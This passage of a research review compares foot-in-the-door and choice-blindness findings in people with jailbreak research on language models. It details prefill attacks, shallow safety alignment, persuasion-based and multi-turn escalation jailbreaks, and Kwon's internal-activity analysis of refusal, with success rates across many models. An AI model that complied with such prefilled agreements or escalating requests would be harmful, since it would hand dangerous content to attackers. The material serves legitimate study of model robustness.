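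Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the method to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements on a paper form, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and revealed new wording. A person who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

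Participants noticed about 47 per cent of these reversals, counting those they mentioned only when the researchers explained the trick. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. People with extreme ratings were more likely to notice, but even when the original rating was 1 or 9, they missed almost a third of the reversals. Participants who described their moral convictions as strong were no more likely to notice than others.

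The researchers also examined the reasons participants gave, because people might have missed a reversal simply by not paying attention. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read the transcripts and judged which position each person was defending. All three agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Detection rates vary widely. Swedish voters surveyed during an election campaign noticed no more than 22 per cent of altered answers in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013). In Argentina, participants in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* noticed 40 per cent of 131 altered answers. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* found almost the same rate, 107 out of 264, and concluded that poor memory alone doesn't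 explain choice blindness.

People who noticed the discrepancy almost never suspected that someone else was responsible. In the park, they said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The Argentine participants also assumed they had made a mistake, and none suspected a trick. They rejected the answer as a statement of their opinion but still believed they had given it. Comparing people who noticed with people who didn't therefore can't show how people respond when they think someone else wrote the answer.

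*Depolarizing American voters* comes closer to that comparison. Participants corrected only 12 per cent of altered answers in an experiment that used a paper form and a magic trick, but 41 per cent in a second experiment with a less unusual procedure. The paper suggests that people take answers in their own writing as evidence of what they think, because otherwise they must have made several large errors. If so, an outside explanation would weaken the inference, much as a dollar did in the petition experiment. A computer fault is more believable than a paper form that changes by itself. However, the experiments also differed in the number of altered answers, the instructions and whether people explained their answers aloud or in writing, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

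### Whether the new opinion lasts

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) studied what happens after people accept an altered answer. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political proposals from 0 to 100. The researchers then went over four answers with each participant, including two that the software had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only had to read out and confirm their positions, while the others also had to explain them. Everyone could change an answer by pressing a button.

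In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people corrected 48 and 50 per cent of the altered answers respectively. Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and again after about a week. The table shows how far their opinions had moved towards the altered answer, calculated from the researchers' pooled estimates for both experiments.

| Task and time of new rating | Corrected the altered answer | Accepted it |
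|---|---|---|
| Confirmed only, minutes later | 3.0 points | 19.6 points |
| Confirmed only, a week later | 1.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Also gave reasons, minutes later | 3.9 points | 30.3 points |
| Also gave reasons, a week later | 1.7 points | 20.2 points |

Where people had accepted the altered answer, 41 to 47 per cent of their ratings a week later were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original answer. Where they had corrected it, the figure was 8 to 10 per cent, slightly below the 12 to 17 per cent for answers the researchers had not altered.

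Participants were not randomly assigned to accept or correct an answer, so the two columns could differ for other reasons. People were less confident about the opinions on which they accepted a change, and such opinions might have drifted anyway. But in the first experiment, initial confidence only weakly predicted how far opinions moved. The experimenters also chose at random which answers to alter, so comparing altered with unaltered answers avoids the problem. In the first experiment, the two differed by 12.8 points a few minutes later. If the whole effect came from the 52 per cent of altered answers that people accepted, it would be about 25 points for those answers, close to the 24 that Strandberg and colleagues observed.

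The evidence that giving reasons increases the shift is weaker. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, the group that gave reasons did not shift significantly more than the other group in either experiment. The difference appears only among the answers people accepted. People who had to give reasons corrected somewhat more answers, so the answers they still accepted may have been about opinions that were easier to change.

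People can also persuade themselves by arguing for a position they know somebody assigned to them. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 1954 role-playing experiment by Janis and King, in which people who argued aloud for an estimate moved closer to it than passive listeners did. Some of the change after choice blindness may therefore come from the arguments participants produced themselves, not from mistakenly believing that the altered answer was theirs. But opinions also moved by almost 20 points when people only confirmed an altered answer.

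Other choice blindness studies limit how far this one generalises. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that people came to prefer a face they had been given as if they had chosen it, but the change had disappeared a week later. In the Argentine study, nobody who had initially favoured one of the presidential candidates changed their voting intention. An altered answer can change people's opinion on a particular policy without changing a commitment they have made many times before.

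### Authorship and the reasons for an act

The foot-in-the-door experiments are limited evidence about whether people must see the first act as their own, because payment, pressure and praise change how people explain an act, not whose act they think it was. Someone paid a dollar to sign a petition still knows that she signed it. The payment studies moderately support the claim that an outside reason for the first act weakens the effect. Support is much weaker for the claim that a new self-image causes the later agreement. That claim rests mainly on Burger and Caldwell's experiment and conflicts with two experiments by Gorassini and Olson.

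Choice blindness experiments also show that an answer can influence people who only believe they gave it. But they don't establish that this belief is necessary, because no group saw the same altered answers attributed to someone else. An experiment could test this by presenting each altered answer as either the participant's own or a stranger's, and asking both groups to explain the reasoning behind it. If opinions moved equally in both groups, the content of the answer and the work of defending it would account for the change. A larger shift among people who thought the answer was theirs would be the first direct evidence that this belief adds to the effect.

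## How a pre-filled agreement weakens refusal

A chat model processes an entire harmful request before it starts generating its reply. The most likely start to that reply is normally a refusal. A pre-filled agreement replaces the refusal, and the most likely text after an agreement is the answer itself. Researchers have measured each of these steps, mostly in small open-weight models.

### Refusal in the first few words

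The evidence that refusal depends on the opening words goes back to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which examined two chat models built from Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Each model usually opened its refusals with the same few words. Across 330 harmful requests, the Llama model began 96.1 per cent of its replies with one of two stock phrases, and the Gemma model began 96.7 per cent with a single phrase.

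To find out how far into a reply the safety training reached, Qi and colleagues paired each request with a harmful answer that another model had written. They ran each chat model and its base model through the answer token by token, and compared the two models' predictions at every position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_k = Σ_v P_chat(v) × log( P_chat(v) / P_base(v) )

Here v runs over every token that could come at position k, and both probabilities depend on the request and on the harmful answer up to that point. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities to every token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety training raises the chance of a refusing first token from 5 to 98 per cent. If all other tokens count as one alternative, the divergence is about 2.8. If training raises the chance of a later token only from 55 to 60 per cent,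 the divergence there is about 0.005.

The measured divergence between a chat model's next-word predictions and those of a model with no safety training was high over the first few tokens of harmful answers and much lower afterwards. Once they were a sentence into a harmful answer, the two models made much the same predictions. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment.

Openings can also make a model look safe when it was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers pre-filled the start of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the wording. The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4 per cent to between 1.0 and 14.1 per cent. Both models had learned from the ordinary writing in their training text that help seldom follows a refusal.

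To test the attack, the researchers pre-filled the first words of harmful answers. The Llama chat model, which otherwise almost never gave harmful answers, did so in 42.1 per cent of cases after 5 pre-filled tokens, 51.5 per cent after 10, 56.1 per cent after 20 and 57.0 per cent after 40, as judged by GPT-4. These openings were the beginnings of actual answers, so the figures don't show the effect of an opening that only agreed to the request. The rate levelled off, and even after 40 tokens the model avoided harmful content in 43 per cent of cases, so its safety training must have had some influence beyond the first few words.

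Experiments with further training gave more direct evidence that the first tokens matter. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 per cent and changed its predictions most at the start of the reply. When they repeated the training with a penalty for departing from the original predictions, much stronger on the first five tokens than on later ones, the rate reached only 4.6 per cent.

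A model can also, by chance, answer a request it would usually refuse. When the researchers varied the settings that control random sampling, the same chat model gave harmful answers to 54.9 per cent of the requests without any prefill. They attribute this to replies that happened not to begin with a refusal. In those replies the model generated the opening words itself, and the result was much like that of a prefill. The comparison gives no sign that the source of the opening made much difference, though it wasn't controlled, because the number of attempts and the sampling settings differed.

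Later measurements agree with the 2024 ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports a divergence of about 1.8 early in the reply and about 0.5 later on for Llama 3.1 8B, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. But how deep safety training goes depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, and that the resulting models were also harder to jailbreak with pre-filled openings.

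### Why training changes the start most

A pre-filled agreement weakens refusal partly because the people who write example replies for training don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. Later stages of training score replies that the model generates, but once nearly all its replies to harmful requests begin with a refusal, harmful beginnings are too rare for the training to correct what follows them. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero but, if that token is already there, gives the rest a probability of one. Such a model would pass any ordinary safety test but produce the harmful answer whenever somebody supplied the first token.

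Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason that applies even when the training data contains complete refusals. Training on an example raises the score of each token in it by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, this factor is 0.95. If it gives a word in the middle of the refusal a probability of 0.9, because the earlier words make it predictable, the factor is only 0.1. The base model can already continue a refusal, so training mainly teaches it to start one.

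They call this tendency autoregressive consistency, meaning that next-token prediction extends whatever the text has begun. The model doesn't need to recognise the text as its own. They also prove that if the base model gives every late token a probability above 1 − ε, changing the model's weights affects its late predictions by less than C√(2ε) for some constant C, so the early tokens dominate the training. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token did rise steeply after the first few positions, but it settled at around 0.5, well short of the near-certainty that the proof assumes. The argument is therefore better at explaining why training affects the early tokens most than why it would affect only those tokens.

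Lyu and colleagues also tested whether harmful text has to come at the start of a reply to weaken refusal. Using a Llama-2 chat model that they had further trained to refuse, they cut a refusal off at a random point, added a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The partial refusal did not make the model less likely to continue with harmful content. With 25 harmful tokens, it did so in 76.6 per cent of cases after a partial refusal and in 75.3 per cent when the tokens came at the very start.

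This result fits poorly with the idea that a model stays consistent with a position it has taken. The assistant's turn began with a refusal, but the model followed the most recent text instead of returning to that refusal. However, the researchers had supplied both the refusal and the harmful words, so the experiment can't show whether a refusal the model generated itself would have held up better.

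### A worked example

Skipping the refusal can greatly increase harmful output even if the model itself doesn't change. If a hypothetical model agrees to a harmful request 1 per cent of the time, and gives harmful content in 95 per cent of those cases, it normally gives harmful content 0.95 per cent of the time. If someone pre-fills the agreement every time, the rate becomes 95 per cent.

The women in Freedman and Fraser's first experiment, by contrast, could still refuse the home visit. Agreement rose from 22 to 53 per cent, so some of them must have responded to the same request differently than they otherwise would have. The 94-point rise in the example could occur without any such change.

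In practice the pre-filled rate could be lower. The 95 per cent figure comes from cases in which the model agreed without a prefill, and those may have been the milder requests. A prefill forces agreement to all the other requests too. If only 60 per cent of these other requests led to harmful content, the pre-filled rate would be about 60 per cent. A rate well below 95 per cent is therefore not evidence that the model has noticed that someone else wrote part of its reply.

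The chance of getting a harmful answer also rises with the number of attempts. At 0.95 per cent per attempt, five attempts at the same request give about a 5 per cent chance of at least one harmful answer, and 115 attempts give about 67 per cent. A comparison between prefilling and no prefilling is fair only if both get the same number of attempts.

### Prefilling 50 open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models. They tried 23 kinds of opening, in five versions each, on 179 clearly harmful requests, and for comparison sent each request 115 times with no opening. Two judge models assessed the replies without seeing the openings. An attempt counted as successful only if one judge rated the reply as strongly helpful for the harmful purpose and the other classed it as harmful.

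Without prefills, the results varied widely. In 115 attempts per request, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83 per cent of the requests, while some other models refused almost everything. If all requests were equally hard, a success rate of about 1.5 per cent per attempt would be enough to produce the 83 per cent figure. With prefills, again counting any success in 115 attempts, the figure approached 100 per cent for nearly all of the large recent models. The best single kind of opening, with five attempts, succeeded on 74 per cent of requests with GLM-4.7 and on more than 90 per cent with four other large models.

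Within most model families, success rates were similar at every size, and in one family of reasoning models the larger versions were more vulnerable. The content of the opening mattered much more than model size. Across six large models, a generic agreement succeeded on an average of 19.6 per cent of requests, compared with 47.1 per cent for an agreement that named the request. If agreeing were enough to commit a model to continuing, the generic agreement should have succeeded more often. Commitment could still explain the difference if a specific promise binds more than a vague one, but so could simple text continuation, since an opening that names the subject gives the model more information about what comes next.

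Prefills also had a large effect on base models, which have not been trained to refuse. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Base, the most effective kind of opening raised the success rate from 33.5 to 89.4 per cent. A base model may respond to a bare request with something other than an answer, and an opening makes clear that an answer comes next. This probably explains some of the effect in chat models too.

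Reasoning models, which generate reasoning before the final answer, were sometimes more robust. With Qwen3-Next Thinking, at least one of the 115 attempts succeeded on 75 per cent of requests. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was only 25 per cent when the opening was placed in the reasoning, but at least 99 per cent when the attack bypassed the reasoning. Openings made for a particular model did better than general ones. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, an opening that imitated the model's usual reasoning succeeded on 54.8 per cent of requests, against 32.4 per cent for the best general kind. This might mean that models follow text more readily when it resembles their own, but the imitation also differed in content, which could explain the result instead.

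In several reasoning models, a successful opening led to harmful text in the reasoning, but the model often refused in its final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the harmful text was typically detailed and well organised. The final refusal matters just as much for the comparison with people, because the model followed the opening at length and then went back to refusing when a new part of the reply began. This fits a refusal habit tied to the start of an answer, and fits poorly with the idea that the opening had changed the model's view of what it was willing to do.

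### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A model might comply after a prefill because it no longer detects that the request is harmful. Kwon (2026) tested this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* by examining the internal activity of several small chat models. The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused all 100 harmful requests under normal conditions, but only 3 after a short pre-filled agreement.

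The pattern was similar in three other models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, where refusal fell to between 0 and 5 per cent. Two larger models resisted more, with refusal falling from 98 to 24 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 to 15 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that size brings no general benefit. Kwon measured the effect of a single short opening, whereas Struppek and colleagues compared sizes by whether any of 115 attempts succeeded, a measure that can hide moderate differences.

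To study how the models represented harm, Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier, on their internal states at the last token of each request. The probe distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the requests that the model answered after the prefill had an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

The prefill could not have changed these scores, because a language model processes text from left to right and words added after the request can't affect what it computed at the request. The probe shows that the signal was already strong at that point, so the model's compliance was not the result of misclassifying a dangerous request as innocent.

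A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Kwon also tried a weaker, noncommittal opening. With this opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the other 29. The probe's harm score modestly predicted which requests the model would refuse, ranking a refused request above an answered one between 63 and 72 per cent of the time. Detecting harm therefore still influenced the model's reply somewhat, but a stronger opening outweighed that influence.

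Other work also separates registering harm from refusing. *HARC* (2026) reports that, in five model families, the internal signals for harmfulness and refusal point in different directions in some layers. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) measured how far the model's internal state leaned towards words of refusal, such as "sorry", and words of harm, such as "illegal", at each token of the pre-filled opening. Both signals weakened as the opening went on. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harm signal was still above that level.

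Yang and colleagues found that prefilling still worked on two models newer than Kwon's, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. A short fixed opening raised the rate of harmful answers from 0 to 82.7 per cent in Gemma-4-E4B and from 0 to 77.3 per cent in Qwen3.5-4B, which they ran without its reasoning mode. In the older Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 1.9 to 65.2 per cent. With 500 pre-filled tokens, all three rates were above 90 per cent. A separate classifier judged only the text that the models added.

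### The early part of the reply

Kwon then tested where in the reply the opening had its effect by changing the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers at each token. The states for harmful and harmless requests differ along a particular direction, and adding this direction while the model processes its reply strengthens the harm signal at those tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this brought refusal back to 48 per cent. Adding random directions of the same size brought it back to 14 per cent on average, so part of the recovery came from disturbing the model.

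A stronger intervention shows why such controls are needed. When Kwon replaced the whole internal state at the start of the reply with one typical of harmful requests, the model refused nearly every time, but it did the same when the replacement came from harmless requests. Almost any replacement broke the link with the opening, and the model reverted to refusing.

To locate the effect, Kwon added the harm direction to different parts of a stretch consisting of the opening and the next 18 tokens:

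| Where Kwon strengthened the harm signal | Replies that refused |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| The point where the reply begins to continue the opening | 9% |
| First half of the stretch | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole stretch | 41% |

The first half had as much effect as the whole, and the second half had almost none. In a follow-up, Kwon left the opening alone and changed only the tokens the model had generated, and refusal stayed at 3 per cent or below. The intervention had to include the opening to work, but it was much more effective when it also covered the next few tokens.

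Kwon also computed the average difference between the model's internal state when it was refusing and when it was complying. Adding this difference early in the reply restored refusal to 74 per cent on a fresh set of requests, while a random change of the same size restored none. The opening had left the model able to refuse but moved it into a state from which refusal was unlikely.

Skipping the refusal was not enough to produce harmful text. When the opening agreed to a harmless task instead of the one requested, the model almost never refused, but it gave no harmful instructions either. When the opening agreed to the requested task, the model gave harmful instructions in 47 per cent of cases. The opening therefore both replaces the refusal and sets the subject of what follows.

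### Cutting the link to the opening

Transformers use attention to draw on earlier tokens when they process a later one. Kwon blocked attention from the first few generated tokens back to the pre-filled opening. This should weaken the opening's influence if that influence depends on the model continuing to draw on the opening.

Blocking attention could also disrupt the model generally, so as a control, Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the input. In another version, Kwon blocked attention to the opening only later in the reply. The table also includes the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, for which Kwon measured only harmful content because a base model has no trained refusal to recover.

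| Attention blocked | Chat model: refused | Chat model: harmful instructions | Base model: harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% | 64% |
| To the opening, early in the reply | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| Same amount, to other text | 1% | 50% | 64% |
| To the opening, later in the reply | 4% | 53% | 61% |

In the chat model, blocking early attention to the opening raised refusal from 3 to 24 per cent, while the control did not raise it. Blocking had a larger effect on content, reducing the share of replies with harmful instructions from 51 to 18 per cent. Well over half of the replies after the intervention neither refused nor gave instructions, so weakening the opening's influence doesn't always restore refusal. Phi-3-mini, from another model family, behaved similarly, with refusal rising from 1 to 25 per cent.

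The intervention couldn't affect the first generated token, because the model computes that token from its state at the end of the opening. The experiment therefore shows only how the opening continues to influence the reply after the first token. The intervention also left most of the compliance in place. Either the first token had already made the rest of the reply likely to comply, or the opening influenced the later tokens in other ways.

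### The same dependence in a base model

The opening also influences the reply in a base model, which is evidence against the idea that safety training created this influence, for instance by teaching the model to suppress its refusal after an agreement. Blocking early attention to the opening cut harmful content in the base model from 64 to 25 per cent, while the matched control left it at 64 per cent. In a larger base model, Qwen2.5-7B, harmful content fell from 68 to 30 per cent, compared with 66 per cent in the control.

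The small base model produced about 61 per cent less harmful content than its control, and the chat model about 64 per cent less. The baselines and text formats differed, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, there is no sign that training as an assistant made the model more dependent on the opening. Kwon concludes that the effect comes mainly from ordinary next-token prediction, in which later text depends on earlier text.

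Safety training did affect what replaced the harmful text. When the intervention made compliance less likely, about 24 per cent of the lost probability went to refusal words in the chat model, compared with 3 per cent in the base model. So the chat model has a learned tendency to refuse, which the opening normally outweighs.

The base model depended on the opening about as much as the chat model did, even though Kwon gave it plain text with no role markers or other formatting to identify the opening as the assistant's words. Asvin G. and Lindsey's evidence also suggests that base models do little to distinguish their own text from other people's. The base-model result therefore counts against the idea that a prefill works only because the model tries to stay consistent with a self-image.

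A chat model could still tend to be consistent with itself, in addition to this general dependence. Kwon never told the models who had written the opening, so the experiments can't show whether telling them would matter. They also can't distinguish a model that simply continues the opening from one that treats it as evidence about its situation, because both would depend on attention to the opening. A base model, for example, may infer from an agreement what kind of document it is in. Base models also have some of the assistant's habits, since the web text they learn from now includes chatbots' replies.

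The experiments themselves also call for caution. Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, tested the full set of interventions on only two chat models, both with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Kwon detected refusals by searching replies for a fixed list of phrases, which misses unusual refusals and can mistake an evasive reply for compliance. In a check of 50 pre-filled replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the list classed 48 as not refusing, and 45 of those contained coherent harmful content, which suggests that this method didn't distort the main result.

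Blocking early attention to the opening did not clearly restore refusal in the larger Qwen2.5-7B chat model. After the prefill, 24 per cent of replies were refusals, compared with about 20 per cent when attention was blocked. But harmful instructions fell from 16 per cent of replies to none, compared with 23 per cent in the control. The dependence of harmful replies on the opening therefore seems more general than the return to refusal. Kwon's chat models also answered without a separate reasoning stage, so the experiments don't explain how some reasoning models return to a refusal after following a harmful opening.

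## Whether harmless openings and harmless earlier turns raise acceptance

The closest match to the 1966 experiments is a conversation in which the model answers a safe question before the user asks for something it often refuses. A reply that begins with safe text and turns harmful partway through is a looser match.

Safe text at the start of a reply seems to make harmful text more likely later, although the studies don't isolate the reason. The evidence on earlier turns conflicts. A single harmless exchange raised compliance by 36 percentage points in one large experiment and lowered it by about 18 in another, even though the second experiment included all three models from the first. Much of the difference is probably due to what the first question asks for.

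### Safe text before harmful text in one reply

*AdaPPA* (2024), an early study, describes an attack that works entirely through the user's prompt, which supplies text and has the model begin its reply with it. In one comparison, on the small model ChatGLM3-6B, this text was part or all of a harmful answer, either alone or after a stock safe response and a phrase marking the change of direction.

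| Supplied text | A third of the harmful answer | Two thirds | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer only | 29.8% | 29.2% | 27.1% |
| Safe response, then harmful answer | 57.3% | 63.3% | 64.8% |

Adding the safe response roughly doubled the success rate. The paper attributes this to the safe response looking like a finished answer, after which the model is less likely to refuse. But the comparison doesn't include the safe response alone, and the linking phrase may have caused some of the rise. Rewording the request also had a large effect, raising success to between 48.5 and 54.6 per cent without any safe text.

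In *Sugar-Coated Poison*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had the model write the harmless text itself. Their prompts first asked for the harmless opposite of a harmful goal, then led the model from there to the harmful goal. With up to three tries per request and GPT-4 as the judge, the attack succeeded on an average of 87.2 per cent of 520 harmful requests across six models. The rate ranged from 46.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B to 100 per cent for Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek-R1. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

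Jailbreaks succeeded more often when the models produced 512 tokens of safe text than when they produced 256. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model that has generated a lot of harmless text attends too little to the dangerous part of the prompt to refuse. In a small Llama 3 model, attention to the request faded as the reply grew longer, and attention to the second half of the request fell almost to zero.

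The attention measurements are weak evidence for this. An attention head divides a fixed total weight among the tokens it can draw on, so the request's share tends to fall as any reply gets longer. If every token gets equal weight, a 20-token request's share falls from 100 per cent at the start to about 4 per cent after 512 tokens of reply, whether the reply is harmless or not. Kwon changed the attention for agreeing openings to see whether refusals returned, but Wu and colleagues didn't run a similar test. They also changed both the prompt and the length limit when they compared 256 tokens with 512.

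One of their own results shows that safe text doesn't always help the attacker. As a defence, they made the model begin its reply by explaining the key action words in the request. The attack's success rate fell from 91.8 to 35.8 per cent for GPT-4 and from 100 to 22.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. This explanation is also a harmless opening, so the effect of a harmless opening must depend on what it is about.

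Qi and colleagues found that safety training is shallow, which offers a simpler explanation for both attacks. If safe text fills the first few tokens of a reply, the harmful part begins in the middle, where refusals are rare. This explanation applies no matter who composed the safe text, and the attack worked both when the prompt dictated the text and when the model composed it. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether authorship mattered.

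Neither attack closely resembles the foot-in-the-door procedure. In both, the prompt sets out the whole task, including the harmful part, before the model generates anything, whereas the women who answered questions about soap didn't know that a second request was coming. The jailbreak studies therefore provide evidence about where in a reply a model refuses, but not about how granting one request affects the response to the next.

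### The commitment experiment

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven principles of human persuasion also work on models. The principles come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning enabled, how to make six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, for a total of 126,000.

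The commitment principle is a version of the foot-in-the-door technique. The user first asks how to make a related but less restricted substance, then asks about the regulated one after the model answers. In the control condition, the user asks about the regulated substance directly.

| Principle | Control | With persuasion | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% | 22 |
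| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity (little time left) | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Average | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

These figures include partial answers, in which the model named ingredients but left out details such as quantities or temperatures. Commitment had the largest effect, equivalent to about r = .38. That is more than twice the .17 that Dillard and colleagues estimated for people, and slightly above the .32 in Freedman and Fraser's soap experiment. However, the researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which leaves more room for any influence to show.

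The prompts in the control column used no persuasion and concerned the same substances and models, yet compliance ranged from 19 to 57 per cent depending on the wording. This variation is a reason for caution. Meincke and colleagues likewise warn against ranking the principles, because each result depends on the particular prompts used.

An earlier version of the study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), shows more clearly that a small change of wording can move a model from almost never complying to almost always complying, without any earlier commitment. The study asked the older GPT-4o mini how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. The model complied in 0.7 per cent of conversations when asked directly and in all 1,000 conversations in which a question about a harmless compound came first. However, it also complied 99.9 per cent of the time with the control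 prompt for the liking principle, which praised humans in general and then asked for a favour.

The effect also appeared in the same study's insult test, where GPT-4o mini insulted the user in 18.8 per cent of conversations when asked directly and in 100 per cent after it had used a milder insult. Rates for the other principles' control prompts ranged from 2.1 to 90.4 per cent. In further tests with other insults and drugs, commitment was still the most reliable of the seven principles, so its effect was not limited to one pair of requests.

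Both studies compare two-turn conversations with one-turn conversations. The extra turn contains a granted request, but it also introduces chemistry and shows the assistant giving instructions. Any of these could have raised compliance. Separating their effects would require a control conversation in which the model first grants a harmless request for something other than a recipe.

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they suggest two causes. Training text contains many examples of people following through on commitments, and later training rewards replies that seem cooperative. Neither cause requires the model to draw a conclusion about itself. A model could reproduce the human pattern because it is common in its training text.

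The commitment prompts may also have worked well because two ordinary chemistry questions in a row don't look like persuasion. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and Shapiro say that compliance falls sharply when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, so the researchers had to hide cues such as time pressure among dull details.

### Who wrote the first reply

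The commitment result is evidence about self-attribution only if the model generated the first answer itself, which it probably didn't. In the 2025 study, Meincke and colleagues describe sampling the first reply once and reusing it in every later conversation for two other principles, reciprocity and scarcity. They don't say whether they did the same for commitment. In their summary of the 2026 study, a model answers the easier question first, but they don't say whether it produced a new answer each time.

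Jordan (2026) tested the same version of GPT-5 mini in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* and gives the clearest description of the commitment treatment, calling it "scripted prior compliance".

A scripted reply is off-policy text even if the same model once generated it in another conversation. If the experiment used scripted replies, it would resemble prefilling, except that the inserted text fills an earlier turn instead of the start of the current one. A rise from 47 to 83 per cent would show that compliant text in the assistant's turn affects what follows, whether or not the model produced it in that conversation. It would not show that the model can ignore authorship, because the role marker presents the scripted reply as the assistant's own and the model may have treated it that way.

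Scripting also has the advantage that every conversation in the treatment group contains the same granted request, so there are no refusals to count or exclude. As with a prefill, the comparable human figure is the estimated effect on women who granted the soap request.

### Escalation over many turns

Other researchers have modelled multi-turn jailbreaks on the foot-in-the-door effect. Jordan cites two such studies, one by Zhenhua Wang and colleagues from 2024 and one from 2025, and reports that their average success rates were between 84 and 94 per cent.

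The later study, *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), used a second model to write 12 requests that led in small steps to a harmful goal. The target model's answers stayed in the conversation. If the target refused a request, the method deleted that request and either tried a bridging one or asked the target to revise its previous answer. Averaged across seven models, the method succeeded on 94 per cent of the requests in one benchmark and 91 per cent in another, as judged by GPT-4o.

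These rates don't measure the size of a foot-in-the-door effect. Weng and colleagues compared their method mainly with other jailbreaks and allowed three attempts at each harmful goal. They also rephrased bridging requests until the model accepted one, and used an average of 16 queries per goal. A direct request with a 5 per cent chance of success would succeed at least once in 16 independent tries about 56 per cent of the time.

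Deleting refusals, as the escalation method does, also leaves a conversation in which the assistant has agreed to everything. In an observational study that Jordan cites, attacks succeeded in 54.7 per cent of conversations overall but in only 6.6 per cent of those that began with a refusal. Some of that gap must reflect harder requests, but other work Jordan cites found that inserting examples of refusals does reduce attack success.

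When Weng and colleagues removed the bridging requests and the revisions from their method, the success rate fell from 92 to 75 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 98 to 59 per cent for Llama 3 8B, and to 76 and 80 per cent for two Qwen models. The series of rising requests therefore accounted for much of the method's success, though these tests don't show whether it worked through commitment, a gradual change of subject or the examples in the earlier answers.

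The revision prompts come closest to testing consistency, because they pointed out where an answer fell short of the request and urged the model to stay in line with the conversation. Removing the revisions and these prompts lowered the jailbreak's success rate from 98 to 63 per cent on Llama 3, but only from 92 to 91 per cent on Llama 3.1. The appeal to consistency may have helped on Llama 3, but so may the revisions themselves, since each one added a more harmful answer to the conversation.

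Another test varied which steps the conversation included. The attack worked well with only the later, more harmful requests, but much less well when the conversation jumped from the mild early requests to the final one. This is nearly the opposite of the procedure used with people, in which one mild request was enough. If the first small concession changed which requests the model would accept, the mild steps should have mattered more. The result is easier to explain if each answer makes a slightly more harmful one likely to follow.

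Even the first step was not always harmless. On a 1-to-5 harmfulness scale, the models' answers averaged 2.32 at the first step and 4.23 at the last. Some of the later success may therefore have come from the models continuing mildly harmful text, as when someone pre-fills the start of a harmful answer.

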